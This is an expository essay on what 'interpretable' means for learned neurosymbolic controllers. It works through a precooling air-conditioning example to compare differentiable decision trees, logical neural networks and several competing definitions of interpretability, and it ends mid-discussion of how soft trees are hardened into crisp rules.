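# Can learned neurosymbolic controllers be interpretable, and what should "interpretable" mean?

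## Learned controllers that are built from rules

A controller, which machine-learning papers usually call a policy, is a function that takes the current state of a system and returns an action. A thermostat, for example, takes the room temperature and switches the heating on or off. Engineers write many controllers by hand. In reinforcement learning, a program instead finds the controller by trial and error, often in a simulation. The result is usually a neural network, whose numbers a person can print but can hardly follow. A neurosymbolic controller is also learned, but it takes the form of a decision tree, a list of rules, a logic program or a short piece of code, alone or combined with neural parts. Researchers use these symbolic forms in the hope that people can read them.

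### A house with expensive afternoons

In *Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks*, Graf and Emami (2024) trained controllers for the air conditioning of a simulated house. Electricity costs ten times as much between noon and 6 pm as at other hours, and the controller has to keep the bill down without letting the rooms become uncomfortable.

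The *state* is the information that the controller receives at a given moment. The simulator reports about 50 variables, and Graf and Emami passed four of them to their tree-shaped controller: the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature, the current price of power and a future price. The *action* is the setpoint, the temperature that the air conditioner should hold. After each step the simulator returns a *reward*, a number that falls as spending on power rises or the indoor temperature moves out of the comfortable range. One complete run is an *episode*, and the total reward over an episode is the *return*. Many papers multiply later rewards by a discount factor a little below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning looks for the controller with the highest expected return. The program learns from the rewards alone, without examples of correct setpoints.

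Reward and return can pull apart. Cooling the house hard at eleven uses power and earns a poor reward at that step, but the house then needs little power during the expensive hours, and the return for the day goes up. Building engineers call this precooling. Graf and Emami wrote it down by hand as three rules:

- If power is dear now (current price above 1.5), set 30°C.
- Otherwise, if power will be dear soon (future price above 1.5), set 15°C.
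- Otherwise, set 20°C.

A setpoint of 30°C in effect turns the air conditioner off. The values 15 and 20 come from tuning on June weather.

The same rules make a decision tree, which has a yes-or-no test at each inner node and an action at each leaf:

```
current price above 1.5?
├── yes: set 30°C
└── no:  future price above 1.5?
         ├── yes: set 15°C
         └── no:  set 20°C
```

Anyone can work out by hand what this controller will do. A reader can also find a fault in it without running it. None of its tests involves the weather, so it precools the house on cold days as well as hot ones. The fix is to add a rule such as Graf and Emami's example, "don't precool if it's cold outside". Being easy to follow, check and repair is most of the appeal of rules, and it is why one would want a learning program to produce them.

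### Why the tests have to go soft

Suppose nobody knew the threshold of 1.5 and a program had to find it. Most modern training uses gradient descent. For each adjustable number in the model, the program computes a slope, which is how much the result would improve if that number changed slightly. It then moves all the numbers a small step in the direction that helps. A common version for controllers is the policy gradient, which makes an action more probable in a given state when high returns tended to follow it.

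The test "current price above 1.5" is a step function whose output is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it. If the price is 1.3, moving the threshold from 1.5 to 1.49 leaves the output at 0, so the action and the return do not change. The slope is therefore zero, which gives the program no basis for raising or lowering the threshold. Where the price equals the threshold, the output jumps and the slope does not exist.

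A differentiable decision tree replaces the step with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. Alberto Suárez and James Lutsko published one of the first such trees in 1999, and Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the idea to controllers that learn while they act. In the notation of Graf and Emami, each node computes

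σ(γ(w · x − c)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the list of inputs, w is the list of weights (one per input), c is the threshold, and γ is the steepness of the curve. Training adjusts w, c and γ at every node, along with the contents of the leaves.

Suppose the full weight is on the current price, the threshold is still 1.5 and the steepness is 5. At a price of 1.3, the expression inside the sigmoid is 5 × (1.3 − 1.5) = −1, and the node returns 0.27, so power is "dear" to the degree 0.27. Lowering the threshold by 0.01 raises that output by about 0.01, which gives training a slope to follow. Silva and colleagues derive the general slopes for the steepness, the weights and the threshold, which all contain the factor μ(1 − μ), where μ is the node's output. In this example the factor is about 0.2. In a crisp test, where every condition is either true or false, μ is always 0 or 1,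 so the factor is zero.

Raising the steepness to γ = 100 makes the node nearly as crisp as the hand-written rule, but also nearly as hard to train. It now returns about two billionths, and moving the threshold by 0.01 changes the output by only a few billionths.

Soft tests also change how the tree chooses an action. A crisp tree sends each state down a single path, while a soft tree splits it among all paths. Each node's share is its parent's share multiplied by the parent's output on one branch, or by one minus that output on the other. If the future price in the example above is 2.0, the second node returns 0.92, and 26.9% of the state reaches the 30°C leaf, 67.6% the 15°C leaf and 5.5% the 20°C leaf. Graf and Emami needed a continuous action for their training algorithm, so they averaged the possible actions, weighted by these shares. With one setpoint per leaf, the average is 19.3°C.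 The crisp tree would have set 15°C, and 19.3°C is not a setpoint in any of the three rules.

Each hand-written test concerns one input, while a soft node takes a weighted sum of all four. Training may well produce a sum such as 0.6 times the current price plus 0.3 times the outdoor temperature minus 0.1 times the indoor temperature, which has no ordinary name. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) explains that people usually consider soft trees less interpretable than crisp ones because a soft tree mixes inputs in one test and uses all its paths at once. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another way to train a tree, which keeps the tests crisp and improves the tree step by step with older tree-fitting heuristics, using the gradient only as a guide.

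### Gates that behave like AND and OR

*Logical Neural Networks* (Riegel, Gray and colleagues, 2020) starts from logical formulas instead of trees. It proposes a network whose units match the parts of a formula one to one. Each unit stands for either a predicate (a named condition such as "cold") or a connective such as AND, OR or NOT. Truth values run from 0 to 1. Given a cutoff α above one half, a value of at least α counts as true, a value of at most 1 − α counts as false, and anything between them is undecided.

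Like a node in a soft tree, a gate computes a weighted sum and passes it through a threshold-like function. The two-input AND is easiest to see in the form that Sen, de Carvalho and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Logic Programming with Logical Neural Networks*, give it:

AND(x, y) = β − w₁(1 − x) − w₂(1 − y), cut off below 0 and above 1.

The term 1 − x is how far x falls short of full truth. The gate starts from β and subtracts each input's shortfall multiplied by its weight. When β and both weights equal 1, the formula reproduces the textbook truth table for AND, in which the output is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 for the other three combinations. With the same settings, if "cold" is true to the degree 0.9 and "rainy" to the degree 0.8, the output is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7.

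Free training could turn such a unit into something that no logician would recognise. Constraints on the numbers prevent this:

- β − αw₁ ≤ 1 − α, and β − αw₂ ≤ 1 − α. One false input makes the output false, even if the other input is fully true.
- β − (1 − α)(w₁ + w₂) ≥ α. Two true inputs make the output true.
- w₁ and w₂ are never negative, so a rise in an input cannot lower the output.

NOT x is 1 − x, and OR is defined from AND and NOT, since "x or y" means the same as "not both not-x and not-y". The constraints apply only to inputs that are clearly true or clearly false. For undecided inputs, the gate can take whatever shape fits the data, whereas older fuzzy logics fix the whole shape of AND in advance.

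Training can also remove an input's effect on a gate. Graf and Emami illustrate this with a weather description that starts as the template "cold AND rainy". Suppose the training data contain cold rainy days and cold dry days, both labeled "true", and mild days labeled "false". At the starting weights of 1, a cold dry day scores 1 − 0 − 1 = 0, which is wrong. Lowering w₂ to 0.6 raises the score to 0.4, and at w₂ = 0 it reaches the correct value of 1. On rainy days 1 − y is zero, so w₂ has no effect and those days do not push it back up. The mild days keep w₁ at 1. The gate therefore becomes 1 − (1 − x) = x, and the learned rule is "cold".

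The strict constraints do not allow a weight to reach 0. If w₂ is 0, the first line requires β to be at most 1 − α, which is less than one half, while the second requires β to be at least α, which is more than one half. No β satisfies both. Riegel and colleagues acknowledge this and offer two solutions. One is to add slack variables, which allow a constraint to be violated. The other is a threshold function whose bends shift with the weights, so that an input can drop out while the remaining true-or-false inputs still produce proper logical outputs. With either solution, a unit labelled AND may be computing something simpler than AND by the end of training.

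The designer can start with a rule template that has more conditions than it needs and let training remove the extras. Graf and Emami did this in a small cooling simulation, where the template "hot AND fake", with random truth values for "fake", was reduced to "hot". A gate whose weights end at 1 and 0 can be read as ordinary logic, but it is less clear how to read a weight of 0.4.

### The other families, and what their makers promise

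Differentiable trees and logical networks are both symbolic from the start of training. The alternative is to train a neural network first and then train a symbolic model to imitate it. *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) describes these as the two main approaches in the field, though several of the remaining families use elements of both.

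*Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) trains weighted first-order rules, whose variables can stand for any object in a game. One example amounts to "go right if you don't have the key and the key is to your right". *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) uses a trained network to guide a search for short programs within a grammar that the user supplies. A newer variant, *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (2024), starts the search from programs that a language model proposes. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) distils a network into a tree by fitting the tree to the network's actions, with the most weight on states where a wrong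 action would reduce the return most. Hybrids keep a neural part in the finished controller. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) presents one for video games, in which readable rules select a skill, such as surfacing for oxygen, and a neural network carries it out, because rules for every joystick movement grow too complex to read. *BlendRL* (2024) mixes the action probabilities of a neural policy with those of a logical one.

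Developers of these systems promise roughly three things, most commonly that people can inspect them. Sen and colleagues write that learned rules can be "inspected, understood and verified", and Riegel and colleagues say that an auditor can go through the chain of inferences behind a particular answer.

Verifying a controller means proving mathematically that it has some property. Bastani and colleagues did this for a toy version of Pong, in which a paddle has to keep a ball from falling off the bottom of the screen. The motion of the ball and the decisions of the tree are both piecewise linear, so the claim "a ball that starts in the upper half always gets back there" can be written as a long formula made of linear inequalities. A standard solver searched for a starting position that breaks the claim and found one. Making the paddle slightly longer removed this counterexample.

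An editable controller is meant to let a person change its behavior by changing its text. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) converts distilled trees into Python programs so that an expert who spots a bad rule can rewrite it.

A controller can be verifiable without being readable in any useful sense. The trees that Bastani and colleagues distilled have fewer than 1,000 nodes, which is small for a solver but far too many for most people to read. Editing a controller is harder than reading it, because the editor has to predict how changing a rule will affect the controller's behavior.

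Graf and Emami chose architectures that always produce a tree or a formula, yet they still list "Can we truly achieve interpretability?" among their open questions. They found that the more learnable a model was, the less interpretable it became. They also doubt that one definition will ever suit everybody, because interpretability depends on the domain and the reader. They ask "interpretable to whom?" and point out that some people call neural networks interpretable. The three cooling rules are a small example of this dependence on the reader. A building engineer who sees "set 30°C" on a hot afternoon understands that the air conditioner is off to save money, but the person who lives in the house may well think it is broken.

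## What "interpretable" can mean

The building engineer and the resident can both work out from the three cooling rules that the controller will set 30°C when power is expensive, but only the engineer knows why. The controller is interpretable to both of them if a reader only has to follow the rules, but only to the engineer if a reader must also see the point of them. In many disputes over the word "interpretable", the parties agree about the controller and differ over what a reader should be able to do with it.

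### Several properties under one name

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) complained that papers kept calling models interpretable without defining the word, and that the papers that did define it used it for different properties. Lipton traces the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between what training optimises and what people want. For example, one model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. This was accurate on the hospital's records because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who could wait would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. A person who read the model might notice this problem, which can't be seen from the accuracy score.

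Lipton separates transparency, which is about how a model works, from explanations that people construct after the fact. Transparency then splits into three properties.

*Simulatability* is the strictest. A person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. "Reasonable" is subjective, but human limits keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. The cooling rules pass easily, but larger trees are harder to judge. A balanced tree with 511 tests has 512 leaves, but each decision uses only nine tests. Lipton therefore allows two versions of the property, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed for a single decision. A person could check one of the large tree's actions within a minute and still have no idea how the tree behaves over a summer. Lipton concludes that no class of models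 is inherently interpretable, and that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

*Decomposability* requires every input, parameter and calculation to make sense by itself. The test "current price above 1.5" meets this requirement, but a soft node that adds prices and temperatures does not, even though anyone with a calculator could evaluate it. Parts that seem to make sense can also mislead. Lipton notes that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age or immune deficiency, so the weight is a poor guide to what vaccination does.

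*Algorithmic transparency* is a property of the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution. Deep learning and most learned controllers with symbolic forms lack this guarantee. Graf and Emami started their soft tree from the hand-written cooling rules and found that training sometimes immediately took a large step away from them, especially at high learning rates. A tree can be fully readable even if no one can explain why training produced it instead of another.

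Explanations after the fact include verbal reasons, pictures of what a network responds to, and similar past cases. Lipton points out that people are interpretable only in this sense, since they can give reasons but nobody can trace how their brains work. Anyone who calls human experts interpretable and neural networks opaque is probably using two different meanings of "interpretable". Explanations of this kind can be plausible without being faithful to the process behind the decision, which is a known weakness.

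Lipton deliberately left out reinforcement learning, and none of his properties covers the effects of a controller's actions over time. Each action changes the states the controller acts on next. A reader who can simulate every setpoint may still be unable to predict how warm the bedroom will be at six o'clock, because that also depends on the walls, the weather and the air conditioner.

### Asking what the reader can do

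Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. This leaves open what counts as understanding. Their discussion of evidence is more useful. They thought that much of the field relied on "you'll know it when you see it" to judge interpretability.

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the need for interpretability comes from incompleteness, meaning that the formal statement of a problem leaves out something people care about. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, such as uncertainty about a missile's position, which engineers can quantify and reason about. The cooling reward is incomplete because it counts money and indoor temperature but has no term for noise at night or wear on the compressor. Optimisation will not reveal that those terms are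 missing, but a person who reads the rules might notice. Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for explanation when mistakes do little harm or when long experience has given people reason to trust the system. Their examples are ad servers, postal sorting and aircraft collision avoidance.

They then distinguish three levels of evaluation:

- *Application-grounded* evaluation puts the intended users to work on the real task. Building engineers might search for faults in the controller of an actual building, and the researchers would compare the result with how well explanations written by other people help.
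- *Human-grounded* evaluation uses a simpler task that lay people can do. In forward simulation, participants see an explanation and an input and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see the output too and say what would have to change to get a different one. If the controller has set 30°C and the future price is high, the right answer for getting 15°C is that the current price must fall to 1.5 or below.
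- *Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people. A formal quantity, such as the depth of a tree, stands in for the quality of the explanation.

Functional evaluation is easy to carry out, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class of models. Graf and Emami call some of their learned formulas "fully interpretable" because the weights ended at 0 or 1. This is a sensible functional criterion, but they report no experiment with readers, so it remains an assumption that people understand formulas with such weights.

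With this approach, evidence from one task and one group of people may not carry over to the next controller. Doshi-Velez and Kim hope to find general factors by filling in a large matrix of tasks and methods. One entry might record how well a decision tree of depth under four helps doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. They admit that every entry would require an experiment in a real application.

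### Constraints on the form, and the people who read it

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, treats interpretability as a property of the model itself. Rudin argues that designers should restrict the model's form from the start, using restrictions suited to the domain. A building engineer might require no more than three rules, tests that each use one named variable, and a setpoint that never falls when the current price rises. The cooling rules meet all three requirements, including the last, because the setpoint rises to 30°C from either 15 or 20 when the price rises past 1.5. Rudin argues against training a black box and explaining it afterwards, which could do serious harm in medicine or criminal justice.

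A major advantage of a constraint is that people can check it by inspection and impose it during training, but readers can learn only a limited amount from it. Rudin distinguishes understanding how a model works from understanding how the world works. The rule "Set 15°C if power will be expensive soon" describes what the controller does, but it cannot establish whether precooling saves money, which is a fact about houses.

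Choosing the constraints is difficult. Rudin does not treat even sparsity, the use of few inputs or terms, as desirable in every domain. A neural network can also satisfy the condition about rising prices and still be unreadable. Something outside the model has to justify the constraints, and the natural candidate is the people who will use the model.

*A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (de Araújo, Maia and Pedrini, 2025) reports Zhou and Danks's argument that interpretability depends on the audience and is not intrinsic to a model. A model is interpretable for engineers, for users or for the people its decisions affect, and these groups have different goals. A well-known image classifier told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. "There was snow" is an excellent explanation for the scientist who has to repair the classifier, because it exposes the fault. It may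 be a poor one for someone who only wants to know whether to trust the label "wolf".

The claim "the controller is interpretable" is therefore incomplete unless it names an audience and their task. Researchers can test a claim that names both, so interpretability need not be a matter of taste. A more practical danger, which de Araújo and colleagues take from Herman, is that researchers who optimise for people's approval may build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones.

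### Doubts about the word itself

Some philosophers would rather drop the word "interpretable" than try to fix its meaning. Maya Krishnan makes two separable arguments in a paper that Pedeferri (2021) summarised for a wider audience in *Against Interpretability*. The first is that "interpretable" and related terms have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can say whether a technical property captures them. The second is that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as a justified decision or the absence of discrimination, but they treat it as the goal and overlook other means.

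The cooling controller gives the second argument some support. Graf and Emami ran the hand-written rules on months other than June and could tell from the costs alone that the rules did badly in cool weather. Reading the rules then helped to explain the fault, because they make the likely cause and the repair easy to see. Krishnan's first argument is strong against the unqualified word "interpretable". It is weaker against a statement such as "an engineer can predict the setpoint from these rules", which is precise enough to be shown false.

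Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* also starts from purposes. Grote argues that opacity in medicine is a problem to the extent that it threatens two purposes, that a model should work on new patients and that doctors and machines should make good decisions together. Interpretable design is therefore one strategy among several. A rival approach is reliabilism, which bases trust in a system on its record of being right.

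Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher instead argue that neural networks are already explainable, in the same senses that philosophers of science apply to any other phenomenon. On their account, the full list of weights and calculations explains an output, even though it is very hard to understand. A person interprets an explanation by deriving a more understandable one from it. The interpretation may cover all or part of the original explanation, apply to all cases or to one, and preserve the structure exactly or only approximately. For example, replacing "set 30°C" with "switch off" throughout the cooling rules keeps their structure. If somebody reads three crisp rules off a soft tree, those rules are an approximate interpretation of the tree's own formula, which is the explanation.

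This account clears up much confusion, particularly the idea that complexity makes a thing inexplicable. But it sets a low bar, because almost any model has a partial interpretation that is easier to understand than its complete list of calculations, and what counts as "more understandable" again depends on the reader. On this account, the useful question is which kind of interpretation someone is offering and how much it leaves out.

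### A definition in the form of a diagram

Kevin Murphy writes in his 2023 machine learning textbook that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability exists or ever will. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) quotes this claim and then proposes a mathematical definition. The paper does not present its definition as universal, so it does not strictly contradict Murphy.

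Their definition has three ingredients. The function m is the model. The function h is the user's own reasoning. The translation τ turns the model's variables into the user's terms. The model is interpretable to that user if, for every input x,

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)).

One can let the model compute and then translate its answer, or translate the input and then let the user reason. Both routes must end in the same place:

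```
model's input  ─────  m  ─────►  model's output
      │                                │
      τ                                τ
      ▼                                ▼
user's terms   ─────  h  ─────►  user's conclusion
```

Mathematicians say that such a diagram commutes, and Barbiero and colleagues call the property inference equivariance. For the cooling rules, the check is a table with four rows:

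| Power dear now? | Power dear soon? | Setpoint | Setpoint in the engineer's terms | Engineer's own conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 20°C | cool normally | cool normally |
| no | yes | 15°C | precool | precool |
| yes | no | 30°C | switch off | switch off |
| yes | yes | 30°C | switch off | switch off |

The last two columns agree in every row, so the controller is interpretable to the engineer. A resident who expects normal cooling whenever power is expensive gets the last two rows wrong. Barbiero and colleagues would call the controller partially interpretable to the resident, because they treat interpretability as a matter of degree.

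The definition does not specify whether h is the user's view of what a controller should do or a prediction of what this one will do. Suppose the example includes a cold day when power is cheap now but will soon be expensive. An engineer who asks what a sensible controller would do concludes "cool normally", and the diagram does not commute. It does commute if the engineer has read the rules and asks what this controller will do, because the conclusion is then "precool". Barbiero and colleagues say they are formalising an older idea, that a user can correctly predict a method's results, which fits the second engineer. Yet in their own example, about odd and even digits, the user works out the answer from general knowledge, as the first engineer does. For auditing, h has to be a prediction, because if it is the user's view of the right answer, a fully interpretable controller can never do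 anything the user considers a mistake, and reading it could never expose a fault.

#### Why nobody can check every row

With n yes-or-no inputs, the table has 2ⁿ rows, so two inputs give 4 rows and four give 16. The house simulator reports about 50 variables, which would give about 10¹⁵ rows even if each were yes-or-no. A ten-by-ten picture of black-or-white pixels gives about 10³⁰ rows. This is far below the usual estimate of 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, although Barbiero and colleagues say it is higher. Reaching 10⁸⁰ rows would take about 266 pixels. A table of 10³⁰ rows is still too large to check in full, and checking a sample of rows gives no guarantee about the others.

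Barbiero and colleagues use concepts, a small set of named conditions that stand between the raw input and the output, and give a theorem on when they let a full check take fewer steps. The output must depend on the input only through the concepts, the concepts must keep all the information that the task needs, and the translation must be sound, which means that a concept and its translation apply to the same things. Translating "red" as the Latin "rubrum" is sound, but translating it as "unum", which means "one", is not. If the setpoint depends only on "dear now" and "dear soon", a table of four rows covers every case, whatever the values of the simulator's other variables.

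If a decision tree imitates a neural network that runs an air conditioner, we must check that a reader can predict what the tree will do and that the tree agrees with the network. If the tree itself runs the air conditioner, the first check is enough.

#### Is every function interpretable?

Barbiero and colleagues conclude from their definition that any function is interpretable in principle, if one can find a suitable τ and h. They compare searching for τ and h to how scientists form hypotheses about an unknown mechanism until the predictions fit.

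The consequence is true, and it is easier to obtain than the comparison with science suggests. Suppose an opaque network controls the same house, τ translates each state directly into the name of the action the network takes there, and h is "repeat what you were told". The diagram commutes for every state, although the user has understood nothing, because τ has already supplied the action. The diagram also commutes if τ leaves the state unchanged and h is a complete copy of the network, which no human could run. The definition therefore has little content unless someone fixes τ and h in advance and chooses an h that a real person can carry out.

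Barbiero and colleagues partly address this problem. They acknowledge that some users will struggle to understand a function that is interpretable in principle, and they add in an appendix that the agreement should hold when the model's parameters change. If somebody moves the price threshold from 1.5 to 2, a user who understands the rule can immediately predict the new behavior, but a user who has memorized the old table cannot.

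### A reader with a vocabulary and limited time

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability relative to a user who has a fixed vocabulary, a way of deciding how far each word applies to an object, and a limited capacity for reasoning. A model is interpretable to this user if it meets three conditions, which the paper states as symmetries (properties that stay the same under certain changes).

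*Concept alignment* means that the model's words match the user's understanding of them. If a change to the state makes "hot" more true for the user, it must also make "hot" more true in the model. The size of the increase does not matter, since people also disagree about scales.

*Dependence on concepts* means that the output may change only when a concept changes. If c(z′) = c(z) for two states z and z′, then f(z′) = f(z), where c lists the values of the concepts and f is the model. The crisp cooling rules satisfy this for the vocabulary "dear now" and "dear soon", but a soft version of the same tree does not. With a steepness of 5 and a future price of 2.0, the soft tree sets 19.3°C at a current price of 1.3 and 20.9°C at a price of 1.4. The output changes although neither concept does, since power is not dear now but will be dear soon in both cases.

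*A tractable form* means that the model combines the concepts in a way the user can manage. The user specifies a family of functions, such as linear functions or functions that are constant within regions whose boundaries the user has fixed. The cooling tree is of the second kind, with boundaries at a price of 1.5.

In practice, a model can meet one of these conditions without meeting another. Barbiero and colleagues examined Steerling-8B, a language model built around some 33,000 concepts with human-readable labels. Its predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 of them. That comes close to dependence on concepts, but 500 is far more than a person can easily inspect.

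Meeting all three conditions does not make a controller good. The cooling rules can meet them and still precool on cold days, because they depend only on two price conditions and so cannot respond to the weather.

The paper gives ordinary decision trees no credit for any of the three conditions. Its reason is that reading a tree requires assuming that the inputs mean what the reader thinks they mean, and the other two conditions depend on that assumption. This criticism is fair for a tree that tests pixels, but the assumption is fairly safe for one that tests an electricity price and a thermometer reading.

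#### Proof or user study?

Barbiero and colleagues list three ways to refute a claim of interpretability. A mathematician can show that a model violates one of the symmetries. A benchmark can show what a constrained model can or cannot do. A user study can show that people fail to predict or correct the model on unseen inputs. They argue that the formal properties can be checked by analysis or measurement, without a user study, because once someone has chosen the premises, whether the model meets them is an objective matter.

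Doshi-Velez and Kim want the human evidence first. Neither side thinks volunteers are needed to show that a tree has two tests, but they disagree about what such a fact lets us conclude about readers. If the imagined user is a poor match for real engineers, a controller could satisfy every symmetry and still confuse them, and only a study with engineers would reveal it. Barbiero and colleagues leave open whether their conditions are exhaustive.

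They also claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design, which contradicts Graf and Emami's experience that more learnable models were less interpretable. The evidence for this claim comes from small language models trained on short stories with 623 concepts. A model that predicted words from the concepts alone had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Adding a residual, a channel for information that the concepts miss, closed most of the gap. In their preferred design, the residual cannot interfere with how the concept part learns, and switching it off raised the error to roughly that of the concept-only model. The design is useful, but the accuracy came back through the part that has no named concepts for a reader to follow, so the trade-off seems to remain within the model.

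### Readable rules, explained decisions and real symbols

Delfosse and colleagues distinguish "interpretable" from "explainable", which many papers use as synonyms. Their system NUDGE, which learns weighted logical rules for games, is interpretable because people can read its rules, and explainable because it can also show which inputs mattered for a particular action. Readable rules are not enough for a good explanation, because the explanation should vary with the state and the rules are the same in every state. They point out that an earlier system had readable rules but could not show which inputs mattered.

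NUDGE uses gradients, the slopes that also drive training, to find which inputs mattered. In the soft cooling tree, at a current price of 1.3 and a future price of 2.0, the setpoint rises by about 14.4°C per unit of current price and falls by about 1.3°C per unit of future price, so the current price mattered about eleven times as much. In the crisp tree both slopes are zero, because a small change in either price leaves the setpoint at 15°C. The method therefore can't show which price mattered in the most readable version of the controller. This matters little with two tests, because the reader can simply follow the path, but it shows that readability and explanation by gradients can conflict.

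*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) instead uses "interpretability" for the structure of a model and "explainability" for its connection with what a field already knows. Gambhir and colleagues remark that Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable with the wrong gravitational constant, because its form is the same. In their terms, the resident can interpret the cooling rules, and the engineer can also explain them, because the engineer knows that a cool house stays cool for a while. They think that, in general, no model is explainable without being interpretable. Under the NUDGE definitions, such models are common, because one can compute gradients for any neural network. Both usages are legitimate, but a claim made with one paper's definitions cannot be carried over to the other.

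Graf and Emami also distinguish a system that acts "as if" it were manipulating symbols from one that actually does. A running computer program manipulates symbols, and so do people, somewhat haphazardly. A large language model may produce text that looks like the result of logical steps, but Graf and Emami hold that it manipulates symbols at the level of bits and bytes, not meaningful concepts. This is why they build the logic into the architecture.

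Inference equivariance does not capture this difference. If a neural network returns the same setpoint as the three rules in every state, both controllers have the same table, so the diagram commutes for both or for neither. The inner workings matter because in practice we check only a few states, and knowing the mechanism justifies confidence about the rest. If we could check every state, it would be reasonable to ask why the mechanism should matter.

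The distinction is less sharp than Graf and Emami suggest. A soft tree has the architecture they recommend, but it is not carrying out any of the three rules when it averages its leaves. We have to test the trained system to show whether it manipulates symbols "at the level of meaningful concepts", and we can do this with an intervention. We can force the condition "dear soon" to false inside the controller, without changing the prices, and see whether the setpoint moves from 15°C to 20°C.

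### Claims and the tests that could refute them

The claims in this table concern the cooling rules, or a learned tree of the same shape.

| Sense of "interpretable" | What one may then claim about the cooling controller | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | A person with the rules and the two prices can work out the setpoint by hand in reasonable time. | Readers get setpoints wrong for new prices, or take too long. |
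| Decomposability | Every test and every setpoint makes sense by itself. | One test turns out to be a weighted sum of prices and temperatures that nobody can name. |
| Algorithmic transparency | Training on this task reliably arrives at these rules. | Training from other random starting points produces different rules. |
| Explanation after the fact | "Power is dear" is a true and useful reason for the 30°C setpoint. | The price drops below the threshold, everything else stays the same, and the setpoint remains at 30°C. |
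| Usefulness in a real task | Engineers who have the rules find more faults than engineers who do not. | A trial in which both groups find equally many. |
| Constraint on the form | There are at most three rules, each test uses one variable, and a rise in the current price never lowers the setpoint. | Inspection turns up a fourth rule, a mixed test or a price rise that lowers the setpoint. |
| Relative to an audience | Building engineers understand the rules. Nothing follows about residents. | Engineers cannot say what the 30°C setpoint is for. |
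| A more understandable explanation | "Cool early, then switch off" sums up what the controller does around the expensive hours. | The controller departs from the summary during those hours, or readers find the summary no clearer than the rules. |
| Inference equivariance | For every combination of prices, the engineer's prediction matches the controller's translated output. | A single combination for which they differ. |
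| Dependence on shared concepts | The setpoint changes only if "dear now" or "dear soon" changes. | Two states that agree on both conditions but get different setpoints, as in the soft tree. |
| Explainability in the NUDGE sense | In a given state, the current price mattered more than the future price. | A small change in the future price moves the setpoint more than an equal change in the current price. |
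| Explainability in the physicists' sense | The rules work because a house stores cold for some hours. | Measurements show that precooling does not reduce the power needed in the afternoon. |
| Actual symbol manipulation | The controller sets 15°C because it has found "dear soon" to be true. | Someone forces that condition to false inside the controller, and the setpoint stays at 15°C. |

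## Turning the trained model into crisp rules, and what is lost

Most of the claims in the table above depend on the rules being crisp, but gradient descent needs soft rules, because crisp tests give it no slope to follow. Graf and Emami write that interpretability and differentiability "fight against each other". The usual compromise is to train a soft model and then harden it into a crisp one. The hardened model is a different controller and can perform much worse.

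### How a soft tree becomes a crisp one

Silva and colleagues harden a differentiable decision tree in three steps:

1. At each node, keep only the input with the largest weight. Set its weight to 1 and all the others to 0.
2. Divide the node's threshold by the weight which that input had, so that the threshold applies to the raw input.
3. At each leaf, which holds a probability for every action during training, keep only the most probable action.

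A plain comparison replaces the sigmoid, and the steepness drops out.

A node with two inputs might have weights of 0.6 and 0.5, a threshold of 0.3 and a steepness of 4. For the input (0.2, 0.9), the weighted sum is 0.12 + 0.45 = 0.57, which is 0.27 above the threshold. The soft node returns σ(4 × 0.27) = 0.75, so the condition is more true than false. Hardening keeps only the first input, because its weight is larger, and moves the threshold to 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. The crisp node tests only whether the first input is above 0.5. That input is 0.2, so the condition is now false. The crisp node ignores the second input, which contributed 0.45 of the 0.57.

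If both inputs are drawn uniformly and independently from 0 to 1, the soft and crisp nodes fall on opposite sides of one half, as they do here, 35% of the time. In every such case, the soft node is nearer to true and the crisp node is false. Dividing the threshold by 0.6 gives the right boundary only when the second input is 0, and for any higher value the crisp test is too strict.

The input with the largest weight may not be the most influential, because weights depend on units. Suppose a node gives the price of power a weight of 0.6 and the outdoor temperature a weight of 0.1. If the price varies by 2 over a day and the temperature by 15 degrees, the price changes the sum by 1.2 and the temperature changes it by 1.5, but hardening keeps the price because its weight is larger. Rescaling the inputs before training reduces this problem, but does not help with the node whose weights are 0.6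 and 0.5.

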